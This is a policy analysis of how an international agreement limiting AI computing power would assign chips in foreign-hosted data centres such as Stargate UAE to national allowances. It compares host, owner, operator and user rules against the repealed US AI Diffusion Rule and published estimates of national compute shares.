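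The same example causes a problem for the register, because the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The chips in Abu Dhabi and Texas would form a single cluster in two countries. Article V does not specify whether each state should register its own part or one of them should register the whole. The obvious answer seems to be for each state to register its own part, as long as each entry mentions the link.

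The closest thing to an allowance is an optional limit in Article VI on how many AI chips factories make worldwide each year. The Executive Council could impose it to stop states from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. Inspectors could count the chips at the factory, before they have a host country or a tenant. But if production fell short of demand, governments would probably ask for guaranteed shares. The parties would then have to decide whether chips for xAI's planned site in Saudi Arabia counted toward the Saudi share or the American one.

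### Inspections, withdrawal and the use of force

Several other clauses depend on territory alone. If the Executive Council suspects a violation at a site and calls for a challenge inspection, the host state must grant access within 24 hours. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any party's territory. This quota follows a host rule, so an inspection of Stargate UAE would count toward the UAE's 20 even if the suspect was OpenAI.

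A company that spread its computing over several member states would therefore face more possible inspections, because each new host would add another 20. If many foreign companies used a single host, only 20 inspections would be available for all of them. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States could block an inspection of an American-run site in the Gulf. The UAE could not block the inspection under this rule, but it would have to agree to the choice of inspectors.

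The withdrawal clause also depends on where the chips are. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and either remove all its covered clusters "from its territory" or make them permanently inoperable. If the UAE left, the chips in Abu Dhabi would have to be removed or permanently disabled, whoever owned them. If the United States left, they could stay because the UAE would still be a party, and OpenAI might even be able to keep using them. Scher and colleagues note that the draft does not prevent users in non-member states from renting monitored chips in member states, although the parties could forbid it.

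Article I, however, allows only parties to "own or operate" AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Whether the parties apply this restriction to companies or only to governments could affect hundreds of thousands of chips. If it covers companies from non-member states, Oracle could no longer run the site or own its chips after an American withdrawal, and OpenAI would need to rent from a different owner, or at least have a different company operate the site. If it covers only governments, nothing would have to change.

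The host would also bear the most direct consequences of a serious violation. Article XII permits parties, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or destroy hardware used to develop superintelligence. If OpenAI were breaking the rules in Abu Dhabi, any attack would take place in the UAE. If the UAE accepted this clause, it would have good reason to demand more control over its tenants, whichever state's allowance the chips counted against.

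### A three-country case

Scher and colleagues discuss one cross-border arrangement in their commentary on banned research. A company in one country hires a worker in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Under Article VIII, no party may fund, supervise or host the banned research or supply chips for it, so each of the three states must stop the part in its jurisdiction.

This works for a ban because several states can be responsible for the same violation, but an allowance would count the same chips three times if they were assigned in full to all three states. The research clause is thus a good model for assigning duties but not for counting chips toward allowances.

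### What other proposals assume

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly assume that a state's computing takes place within its borders. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* largely covers how the United States and China could check on each other. It proposes that countries report "the location of their data centers that house AI chips". The meaning of "their" is fairly clear for a Chinese company's data centre in China, but at Stargate UAE it could refer to either of two countries.

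The chip registry in the same report is based on a similar assumption, that data-centre operators own the chips they run. Operators would register the chips they own. If G42 owned the chips and Oracle operated them, Oracle would have no chips of its own to register, and G42 might not count as an operator. A registry for the Gulf would have to require either owners to register their chips or operators to list other companies' chips as well as their own.

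Scher and Thiergart also favour keeping AI chips in few countries, because an agreement would then need the cooperation of fewer governments. For this purpose they care about where the chips are, not who owns or uses them. The Gulf campuses work against this aim because inspectors would need the cooperation of Abu Dhabi and Riyadh even if American companies owned and used every chip.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines a wider range of agreements, including ones to share chips or provide access to them over the internet. In its examples of remote access, the state that provides the computing power keeps the chips on its own territory, so it can sell computing power abroad without giving up physical or legal control of the hardware. In Stargate UAE, by contrast, the United States allows chips to leave the country and an American developer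 uses them remotely. The UAE gains physical control of the chips, while legal control is divided.

The plan for checking compliance requires one state to prove that it is following the rules and another to check the proof. The first state controls both its hardware and its data. In Abu Dhabi, the UAE could prove facts about the building, but OpenAI would hold the model and the training records. The UAE and the US would have to provide the proof together, or the UAE would need a contractual right to OpenAI's records.

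Harack and colleagues also propose that rival states could place some of their chips in a neutral country. A state that left the agreement would risk losing those chips, which would give it a reason to stay. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option but leave it out of their draft. A host rule would work badly with this plan. If the United States and China each placed 100,000 H100-equivalents in Switzerland, all 200,000 would count against Switzerland's allowance, although Switzerland neither owned nor used them. The agreement would have to exempt neutral sites or count the chips there against their owners' allowances.

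None of these works sets out a system of national allowances. Harack and colleagues use "compute budget" to mean the computation that goes into a single model. They note that other researchers use the term for all the computing capacity available to one actor over a period. This second meaning is close to an allowance, but the actor could be a company or a state.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the policies in eight proposals, including those already discussed and others by Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, and by Wasil and colleagues. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, and five include reports on how the chips are used. Baker and colleagues include both, while Wasil and colleagues include only the registry. Only two proposals include checks by computing providers on who their customers are. On this evidence, most of the proposals would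 provide the information needed to apply a host rule, but few would reliably identify the user.

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison has no category for limits on how much computing power each state may have. Two proposals, including the draft by Scher and colleagues, limit chip production instead. National quotas or tradable allowances may have been proposed elsewhere, because the comparison leaves out works that mainly design institutions or introduce a single policy. It also excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, all of which are involved in deciding whether to assign compute to the UAE or the United States.

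### Which designs need an attribution rule

The need for a rule depends on what the agreement adds up.

| Design | What the agreement counts | Is an attribution rule needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each training run | Operations in one run | No, but some state must have the duty to stop the run |
| Size limit for unmonitored clusters | Chips in one cluster | No, but some state must declare the cluster |
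| Limit on world chip production | Chips leaving factories | Only if states receive shares |
| National reports without limits | Data centres, chips or models | Yes, if anyone adds up the reports |
| National limit on capacity | Chips a state has | Yes |
| National limit on use | Operations over a period | Yes, and a user rule needs records of every tenant |

National reports could lead to double counting long before any limits existed. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route to their agreement, beginning with a joint declaration by the US and Chinese leaders. At the next stage, the two governments would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of the data centres. Other countries would start to report how many large data centres they had. The United States might then report a system that OpenAI runs in Abu Dhabi,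 and the UAE might report the data centre that houses it. Adding the two reports together would count the site twice.

If states could trade allowances, the choice of rule would matter less, because the computing might take place in the same building either way. The agreement would still have to specify which state needed to buy. Under a host rule, the UAE could buy unused allowance from the United States and pass the cost on to OpenAI in the rent. Under a user rule, the United States could buy from the UAE.

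Since a limit on each training run avoids most of these difficulties, negotiators would need a good reason to add national allowances. One reason is that the draft's training limits do not restrict how much computing power a state uses to run finished models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that limiting only training would be inadequate if someone had already trained a model that was dangerous to run. An allowance for all AI computing would cover both training and running models.

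Another reason is the fear that a state will accumulate chips, leave the agreement and use them before anyone can respond. A host rule fits this concern best. Harack and colleagues point out that a host state can always seize a site on its territory by force, even if another state normally controls it. The UAE could take over the chips in Abu Dhabi whatever the contracts said, although it would still need people who could run them. A host rule would work less well if negotiators wanted to limit how much each country's developers could train, because OpenAI could expand without using any of the American allowance by renting abroad. A user rule would prevent that, but it would not limit the number of chips the UAE could seize.

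## The US rule of 2025 that counted chips by country

None of these drafts gives each state an allowance, but a US regulation came close. In January 2025, in the final days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited how much computing power most countries could import by the end of 2027 and specified which chips would count towards the limit. The Trump administration abandoned it two days before companies had to comply.

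### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for favoured buyers. The regulation's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, divides the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies with headquarters in these places could generally import chips there without a licence, and no country limit applied.
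- China, Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS would normally refuse applications.
- Everyone else, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS would normally approve applications until the country reached its limit, or "country allocation", and then refuse them.

Each country in the group was allocated 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s, so Saudi Arabia would have had the same allocation as Luxembourg. BIS could double the allocation for a government that gave the United States suitable assurances. Even doubled, the UAE's allocation would have covered only about 40% of the 253,000 H100-equivalents expected in the first phase of Stargate UAE.

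The rule described the allocation as a limit on the chips installed in a country, but BIS planned to measure it by adding up export licences. That total would include chips that BIS licensed but Nvidia never shipped, and omit chips that arrived in 2024. It would presumably also omit the chips that a buyer could import without a licence, up to 26.9 million TPP a year (1,700 H100s). A treaty that limited installed capacity would need an inventory of the chips already in each country.

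### One batch of chips and three buyers

Instead of applying for a licence each time, a company could get one of two authorisations for its data centres. A national authorisation covered one company in one country. A universal authorisation let a company from the United States or one of the 18 partners build in many countries. Chips covered by either authorisation did not count against the host country's allocation.

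Suppose Nvidia sends 40,000 H100s, about 633 million TPP, to a data centre in Abu Dhabi. A buyer without an authorisation would need a licence. Under BIS's guidance for companies, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the chips would then count against the "host country's TPP allocation". They would use 80% of the UAE's allocation and leave room for about 9,900 more H100s until the end of 2027.

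If G42 had bought the same chips under a national authorisation, they would have counted only against G42's own limit for the UAE. The rule set that limit at the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s for the first quarter of 2025, rising to 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. G42 might not have qualified, because it would have needed an arrangement between the Emirati and US governments and would have had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies.

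Microsoft, with a universal authorisation, would face percentage limits instead of a fixed number. It could install at most 25% of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 partners, and at most 7% in any one of those outside countries. As an American company, it would also have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. To put 40,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi, Microsoft would need to own at least 571,000 worldwide. If it owned a million, it could install 70,000 in the UAE, 70,000 in Saudi Arabia and 110,000 in other countries subject to the 25% limit.

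| Buyer of 40,000 H100s for Abu Dhabi | What the chips count against | Limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company without an authorisation | The UAE's country allocation | About 49,900 H100s until the end of 2027 | Uses 80% |
| G42, with a national authorisation | G42's allocation for the UAE | About 40,000 H100s in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Uses all of it in early 2025, or 12.5% in 2027 |
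| Microsoft, with a universal authorisation | Microsoft's worldwide percentages | 7% in one country, 25% outside the partner group, 50% outside the United States | Requires at least 571,000 H100s worldwide |

The country allocation therefore did not limit the total computing power in the UAE. The rule set no maximum number of authorised companies in a country. If G42 and one other company had both reached their national limits in 2027, and companies without an authorisation had used up the country allocation, the UAE could have held about 690,000 H100s. That is nearly 14 times its country allocation, not counting any H100s that Microsoft owned.

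Whether Stargate UAE stayed within the rule's limits would have depended on who owned its chips. If G42 had owned them, the opening phase would have exceeded its limit of 220,000 for the third quarter of 2026 but fitted within its limit for the fourth. If Oracle had owned them under a universal authorisation, it would have needed about 3.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide to keep the opening phase within 7% of its total. The full gigawatt, at 2.02 million H100-equivalents, would have been far above G42's limit, and Oracle would have needed about 29 million worldwide.

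A percentage limit also rises as a company expands at home. Microsoft could have added one chip in the UAE for roughly every 13 it installed elsewhere. This suited a government that wanted to keep most American AI capacity in the United States. It would work badly in an agreement to limit the world's computing power, because building more in Texas would let a company build more in Abu Dhabi. The limit would also have been nearly useless to OpenAI, which would have had to rent chips that counted against another company's limit.

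### When a buyer's status changed

In its guidance, BIS gives the example of a "company ABC" that first imports chips under licence and later obtains a national authorisation. The licensed chips count against the host country's allocation. Once authorised, the company has its own allocation, which does not count against the country's.

The example does not make clear how chips count if they were installed before the company was authorised. Suppose the company brings 40,000 H100s to Abu Dhabi in early 2025, becomes authorised that summer and then imports another 40,000. The new chips count only against the company. If the older chips now also count only against the company, the UAE gets back 80% of its country allocation, which a different company could use, even though the older chips are still in Abu Dhabi.

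The text of the regulation supports the opposite reading, because BIS was to add up everything it had licensed since the start of 2025. On that reading, the first 40,000 chips would stay in the UAE's total and also count towards the company's limit, which applied to all its installed chips. The UAE's total would then be 40,000 and the company's 80,000, which sum to 120,000, although the building held only 80,000 chips. This overlap would have mattered little under the US rule, which never added the two totals, but in a treaty it would be double counting.

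BIS could also revoke a company's authorisation if the company broke the conditions. The rule did not specify whether the company's chips would then count against the host country's allocation. If they did, the UAE could suddenly have 80,000 H100s against an allocation of 49,900 because of the company's breach. A treaty would need to specify when chips move from one total to another and how long a state has to correct an excess it did not cause.

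### Owners, operators and headquarters

The chips' owner had to apply for the authorisation. BIS recognised that "different parties" might own the building, guard it, own the chips, protect the computer systems and have access to the computing power. An owner that could not vouch for all of this had to name the other companies involved, and BIS could ask them for written assurances. If a different company operated the chips, it needed its own authorisation. At Stargate UAE, Oracle would have needed one to run the machines even if G42 had been approved as their owner.

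An operator could need an authorisation for chips that did not count against its limit. The percentage limits applied only to chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, but the limits for national authorisations applied to a company's "installed base" and did not mention ownership. If G42 owned the chips, Oracle operated them and both had national authorisations, BIS would have had to decide whether to count the chips against one limit or both.

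The exemption for small purchases was more explicit. It let an owner from the United States or a partner country count a purchase against the operator's annual limit instead of its own. This would have helped a finance company that bought chips for several operators. A treaty could allow something similar, but it would have to require both the owner and the operator to report the choice. Otherwise, two states might each assume that the other was counting the chips.

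Eligibility depended on where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. A company was eligible for a universal authorisation if either headquarters was in the United States or a partner country. Licence-free imports into partner countries required both to be. Read literally, the rule would have let a G42 subsidiary with its headquarters in Texas meet the nationality test for a universal authorisation but not the one for licence-free imports. BIS could still have refused the authorisation on security grounds. The rule added no definition of "headquarters" or "ultimate parent".

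A similar problem could have arisen with a G42 data centre in France. France had no country allocation, and BIS would normally approve exports there. But the rule also applied country allocations to companies headquartered in countries such as the UAE, wherever they imported the chips. BIS was to add up licences by destination, which suggests that chips in France would not have counted against the UAE, but the wording is ambiguous. A treaty that used both territory and nationality would have to specify which took precedence.

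### Control over users

The user mattered mainly when a company wanted to train one of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Without permission from BIS, an authorised company could not train such a model, even in part, outside the United States and the partner countries, or rent out its servers for such training to a company headquartered outside them. OpenAI would have needed permission to train its best models in Abu Dhabi, and an Emirati developer would have needed it to train a comparable model on Microsoft's servers in Virginia.

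Running a finished model was much less restricted. Authorised companies could let customers use models or rent them servers to run models on, and neither counted against the customer's home country. They could also fine-tune an advanced model in Abu Dhabi, provided this took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training. To enforce that limit, BIS would have needed to know how many operations the original training took, and that training would probably have happened in another country.

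OpenAI could have stored its most advanced models' weights in Abu Dhabi if the data centre met the security requirements and a company from the United States or a partner country owned or operated it. Oracle could therefore have met the second condition as operator, even if G42 owned the site. A treaty could use this test to grant permissions but not to assign data centres to states' allowances, because the owner and operator can come from different states and both satisfy it.

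BIS asked for some of the records that a verifier would need. Twice a year, companies with national authorisations had to report the chips they held, when they had received them and who their current customers were. When applying, they also had to show how they would check that the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Companies with universal authorisations had to report their chips but did not have to send BIS regular customer lists, so the reports would have been more useful for applying a user rule to G42 than to Microsoft.

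### Withdrawal before compliance

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes it as controversial from the start in its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), and Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and warned that it would "stymie American innovation", according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* by the law firm Jenner & Block.

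The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year after the announcement. The department had decided not to enforce the rule but had not finished removing it. GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

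A replacement took much longer than the announcement suggested. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to the blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November, as part of its rule on remote access to chips. That document, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that nobody ever enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

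BIS objected to the rule's complexity and its effects on American business, but it never reported trying and failing to count a country's chips. Its stated reasons therefore do not show that attributing chips to countries was unworkable. Some of the complexity did come from the attribution system itself, which had country allocations, company allocations, worldwide percentages and exemptions. Governments negotiating a treaty might well add more exceptions, since each would have its own companies to protect.

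### What applies in the Gulf now

The repeal removed the country allocations, so US export rules no longer set a TPP limit for the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The requirements for a buyer now depend on the destination, the recipient and the users.

According to the Federal Register, BIS moved the UAE to a more favourable country group in July 2026. This would ordinarily have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips there, but BIS kept it for anyone not on a new list of approved recipients. The Federal Register's summary of the November rule contains no change to this arrangement, so the list presumably still applies. G42 and Microsoft could therefore both import the batch of 40,000 H100s without a licence, although only G42's authorisation has an expiry date.

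Exports to Saudi Arabia still require a licence because of its country group. The November rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. In those five countries, companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS did not announce a similar exemption for Saudi Arabia. Microsoft therefore seems to need a licence to import chips into Saudi Arabia but not into Indonesia, despite the diversion risk BIS sees there.

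Large Chinese customers can trigger a licence requirement in either Gulf state. The July list does not override restrictions based on how recipients use the chips, including the November limit on remote access. If G42, which is on the list, began renting computing power above the November threshold to a company headquartered in China, the transfer would still need a licence. BIS says the duty to get one can fall on the data centre's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, are exempt. To apply this exception, BIS would need to know both who the customer was and what it was computing.

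### From an export rule to a treaty

BIS could count chips going abroad because exporters needed a licence to send them. Counting by export licence would miss most of what a treaty has to count. Chips that never leave the United States need no export licence, and the AI Diffusion Rule set no limit on the computing power there. If G42 had bought chips for a data centre in Texas, they would not have counted against any country's allocation. Export licences would also have missed the chips China makes itself. A treaty would have to count all these chips, and the United States would have to accept limits and inspections that BIS had planned only for other countries.

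Negotiators would also have to decide how to count the chips of authorised companies. BIS could leave Microsoft's chips out of the UAE's total because it trusted Microsoft, but under a treaty with national allowances they would have to count against some state. The simplest change would be to assign them to the company's home state. The 40,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi would then count against the United States if Microsoft owned them, but against the UAE if G42 or an American company without an authorisation did. Because an American company's authorisation would decide which state's allowance its chips used up, the UAE would have good reason to ask for a say in those authorisations.

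Since the rule never operated, there is no evidence of how companies or governments would have behaved under it, such as whether Microsoft would have moved chips to stay below 7%, whether the UAE would have disputed BIS's count, or how BIS would have handled a campus whose owner was unclear. The Gulf states also had no say in the limit of 790 million TPP. They would have one in a treaty negotiation, where it would be hard to persuade governments planning gigawatts of data centres to accept a small uniform allocation.

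## How national shares change with the rule

Negotiators who rejected a uniform allocation would probably start from the computing power each state already has. That amount depends on the attribution rule, and nobody has published a count of the world's AI chips under all four rules. But several research groups have each counted data centres or chips by one criterion, and comparing their results roughly shows how much the rule matters.

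### American operators abroad

Richardson and colleagues' review of 775 projects outside the United States comes closest to a count under an operator rule. For each of 193 countries, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether the country had any "sovereign compute projects". They checked the results by hand and searched Google and industry databases where the tool found nothing clear. They found projects in 123 countries. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, so their data predate Stargate UAE and Humain.

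Chip counts had not been published for most projects, so Richardson and colleagues used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. The projects they found total $360 billion in investment.

| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
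| Other foreign country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value. Most of the investment in Chinese-run projects was in China.

Richardson and colleagues combined the 48% with a figure for location to estimate how much of the world's computing is either in the United States or run by American companies. *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases* (2025), by the market-research firm Synergy Research Group, puts 54% of capacity in the United States, which leaves 46% abroad. If American companies operate 48% of the capacity abroad, they add 0.46 × 0.48, or 22% of the world total, and the American share rises from 54% to 76%. Using the 56% for AI projects instead raises it to 80%.

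The 76% combines all capacity in the United States with the capacity that American companies operate elsewhere, which is not how the American share would be counted under any of the four rules. A host rule would give the United States 54%. An operator rule would give it less than 76% if foreign companies operate any data centres on American soil, which the study did not measure. The states that host the 22% operated by American companies abroad also have a claim to it. If the United States declared 76% of the world's capacity and the other states declared the 46% on their own territory, that 22% would be counted twice and the total would come to 122%.

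### How firm the 76% is

The largest gap in the study is the 36% of investment with no identified operator, all of which the calculation counts as non-American. American companies accounted for about 75% of the value of projects with a known operator. Applying that proportion to everything abroad would raise the 76% to about 88%. Richardson and colleagues also warn that the American share could be overstated, because Chinese data centres are less likely to have American operators and China publishes little about them. Synergy Research Group's figures imply that China has about 15% of the world's capacity. If Chinese companies run all of that, the American total cannot exceed 85%.

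The study also mixes existing data centres with planned ones. This may explain part of the gap, since developers often announce a project before choosing an operator. About 12% of the projects had reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks. A treaty's opening inventory would have to leave out data centres that have not been built. The amount of computing a dollar buys also varies, because construction costs differ and large buyers get discounts.

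The 54% measures electrical capacity in hyperscale data centres, the large facilities of the biggest cloud and internet companies, and much of that capacity serves ordinary websites and storage rather than AI. *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*, published by TechInsights, reports that hyperscale companies had only 44% of the world's data-centre capacity in early 2025.

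AI chips appear to be more concentrated in the United States than data centres in general. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%. If American operators run 56% of the computing hosted elsewhere, counting it would add 14 percentage points to the US host-rule share, bringing it to 89%. It would add 26 points if the host-rule share were 54%.

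### Cloud companies and chip designers

In a study that a Chinese report library lists as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examine nine public clouds with about 70% of the market. They look at where the AI computing is, which country's companies own the data centres and which country's companies supply the chips. A count of public clouds would leave out a data centre that a developer builds only for itself. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes the infrastructure as concentrated in a few regions and a handful of cloud providers, with nearly all the chips coming from one company.

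Attributing compute by the chip supplier's nationality would assign almost all of it to the United States. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip information. That helps explain how far US export controls reach, but the rule would be useless for dividing allowances.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, states that American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. This is not directly comparable with the 56% in the table, because the ITU figure is global and leaves out computing that organisations run for themselves, whereas Richardson and colleagues excluded the United States and included government supercomputers.

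### Chips by owner

For an owner rule, the best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which uses chip sales to estimate who bought the chips. *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

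*Largest AI Data Center*, a June 2026 Epoch AI analysis, shows that the 15.7 million of 20.2 million "chips" Koopmanschap and Barten quote from the same data are H100-equivalents. This matters for a register of serial numbers because one GB300 has a single serial number but counts as about 2.5 H100s.

The companies that own the 15.7 million are all American, so an owner rule would give the United States at least 78% of the total. After China's share, the remaining 17% belongs to "Other" owners, a category that includes Tesla and presumably G42 and Humain. If all these owners were American, the US share would be 94%. The true figure must be lower, but the data do not show by how much.

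These are estimates of purchases, and a treaty would need better evidence of legal ownership. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data explains that Nvidia discloses roughly what share of its revenue comes from its largest customers as a group. Epoch AI divides that share among the companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' own capital spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that the researchers assign ownership "informally", so they may credit a technology company with chips that it owns jointly with investors. An agreement would need stricter rules for a joint venture like the one between Humain, AMD and Cisco.

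The estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with significant uncertainty, that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in during 2024. Even if they were all H100s, 100,000 chips would add only half a percentage point to China's share. China's share also excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. An owner rule would count that computing against the cloud company's home state, while a user rule would count it against China.

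### Chips by location

Researchers know much less about where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15% of the 20.2 million to identified facilities, but that percentage was based on an earlier total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counts 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites, out of roughly 15 million delivered. Those sites would make up about 12% of the 20.2 million.

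Coverage has improved quickly since then. Epoch AI had located 26% of the world's AI computing by the end of March 2026 and 44% by September, according to its *AI data centers*. Its *Methodology* for the location data puts the figure at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

National shares cannot be calculated from the located sites, because the sample depends on where the researchers looked. They began with very large American sites and now accept smaller ones abroad to improve the geographical balance. They also acknowledge that data centres below 100 megawatts, many of which they have not found, could add up to a significant amount.

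The location and ownership data partly rely on each other, so the location data are not an independent check on the ownership data. When Epoch AI does not know which chips are in a building, it infers the type from its estimates of what the owner was buying at the time. For xAI, it does the reverse and estimates the company's chips from the capacity of its data centres.

Epoch AI expects its estimate of a single site's computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site the size of Stargate UAE's opening phase, that range is 181,000 to 354,000 H100-equivalents.

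### Chips by user

In September 2026 Epoch AI published the first comparable estimates of who uses the chips, covering five American developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 30% of the world total. A user rule would count these against the United States wherever the chips were.

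The other 70% has no public breakdown by user. It includes the computing used by Google's and Meta's advertising systems and by the customers of every cloud company, some of whom are foreign. The figures are uncertain even for the five developers. Google DeepMind could have been using between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among its laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. The estimates also do not show which countries each developer's chips are in, so they cannot be used to work out how much American use takes place in the Gulf.

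*Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* measures something closer to what a limit on use would count. It adds up the operations used to train notable AI models each year and assigns them to the developers' countries. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total. When a model has developers in several countries, its operations are divided equally among them, which avoids double counting but doesn't reflect who did most of the work. The data cover only selected models with published estimates and exclude the computation for running finished models, which made up about half of OpenAI's computation in 2025.

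### What the rule does to the Gulf

No dataset gives the UAE's or Saudi Arabia's share under each rule, and the few published Gulf figures measure different things. Khazna holds over 70% of the UAE's data-centre market, according to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*, but that figure covers buildings. Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* reports that only about 1% of Humain's customers for AI processing are in Saudi Arabia. A user rule might therefore assign nearly all of Humain's AI processing to other states, although a few Saudi customers could use far more than 1% of the capacity. Richardson and colleagues found American and Chinese operators in Saudi Arabia, so an operator rule could count some Saudi data centres against China's allowance, though the Americans account for more of the investment.

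SiliconANGLE (2025) misreported Microsoft's 21,500 A100-equivalents in the UAE as 21,500 H100s, which is more than three times as much computing power.

The first phase of Stargate UAE is expected to have 253,000 H100-equivalents, about 1.3% of the world total at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of today's total. Moving them between the UAE's allowance and the American one would hardly change the US share, but they may be most of the UAE's compute. Microsoft has had licences to install roughly 26,000 more in the UAE, which brings the total to about 279,000. A host rule would count all of these against the UAE, while an operator rule would count them all against the United States.

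The effect would grow as the campus expands. The full gigawatt would provide 2.02 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to all Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

### Setting a baseline

| Criterion | US share | China's share | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of hyperscale capacity, end of 2024 (Synergy Research Group) | 54% | About 15% | Includes computing unrelated to AI |
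| Location of high-performance AI computing, 2025 (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | About 75% | No figure here | Secret and smaller sites |
| Location or operator (Richardson and colleagues) | 76%, or 80% for AI | No figure | 36% of investment abroad has no identified operator |
| Owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 78% to 94% | Just over 5% | 17% belongs to "Other" owners |
| User, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 30% identified | No figure | Covers five American developers |

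The datasets consistently show the United States far ahead by location and by ownership, but they are not precise enough to set a baseline, the amount of computing power each state has on the day an agreement begins. The owners grouped as "Other" hold about 13 times as much capacity as Stargate UAE is expected to have when it opens, so a state could leave a whole campus out of its declaration without contradicting any public figure.

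States would therefore have to declare their own chips, and a verifier would need private records to check those declarations. Under an owner rule, it could compare them with the chip companies' sales. Under a user rule, it would need the cloud companies' customer records. Richardson and colleagues note earlier proposals to make data-centre operators keep such records for governments.

The parties would also have to agree on when a chip starts to count. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server factory, and the chips may not run in a data centre until months later. Until then they have an owner but no operator or user, and a host rule could count them against the country where the factory is.

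The baseline date could matter as much to the UAE as the rule. If the baseline had counted the chips working on 18 November 2026, when Epoch AI still listed Stargate UAE at zero, a host rule would have given the UAE nothing for the campus, although the first two buildings were almost ready.

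## Counting one campus by host or by owner

The public figures have too many gaps to show how each rule would affect a particular campus, so this example uses a hypothetical campus with invented owners and users. Its size is close to that of Stargate UAE's opening phase.

The campus is in the UAE and draws 200 megawatts. Each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so there are 100,000 chips. Each counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, roughly the figure for a GB300, for a total of 250,000. An Emirati company owns the building and 40% of the chips. An American cloud company owns the other 60% and operates everything. American customers use 80% of the computing power and Emirati customers use 20%.

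One formula covers every attribution rule:

*A state's total = the sum, over all clusters, of (the cluster's capacity × the share of it that the rule assigns to the state)*

Under a host rule, all 250,000 of the campus's H100-equivalents count against the UAE and none count against the United States. Under an owner rule, 150,000 (60%) count against the United States and 100,000 (40%) count against the UAE.

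The shares of each cluster should add up to 1. If the UAE applied a host rule while the United States applied an owner rule, this campus's shares would add up to 1.6, and it would count as 400,000 H100-equivalents in the world total.

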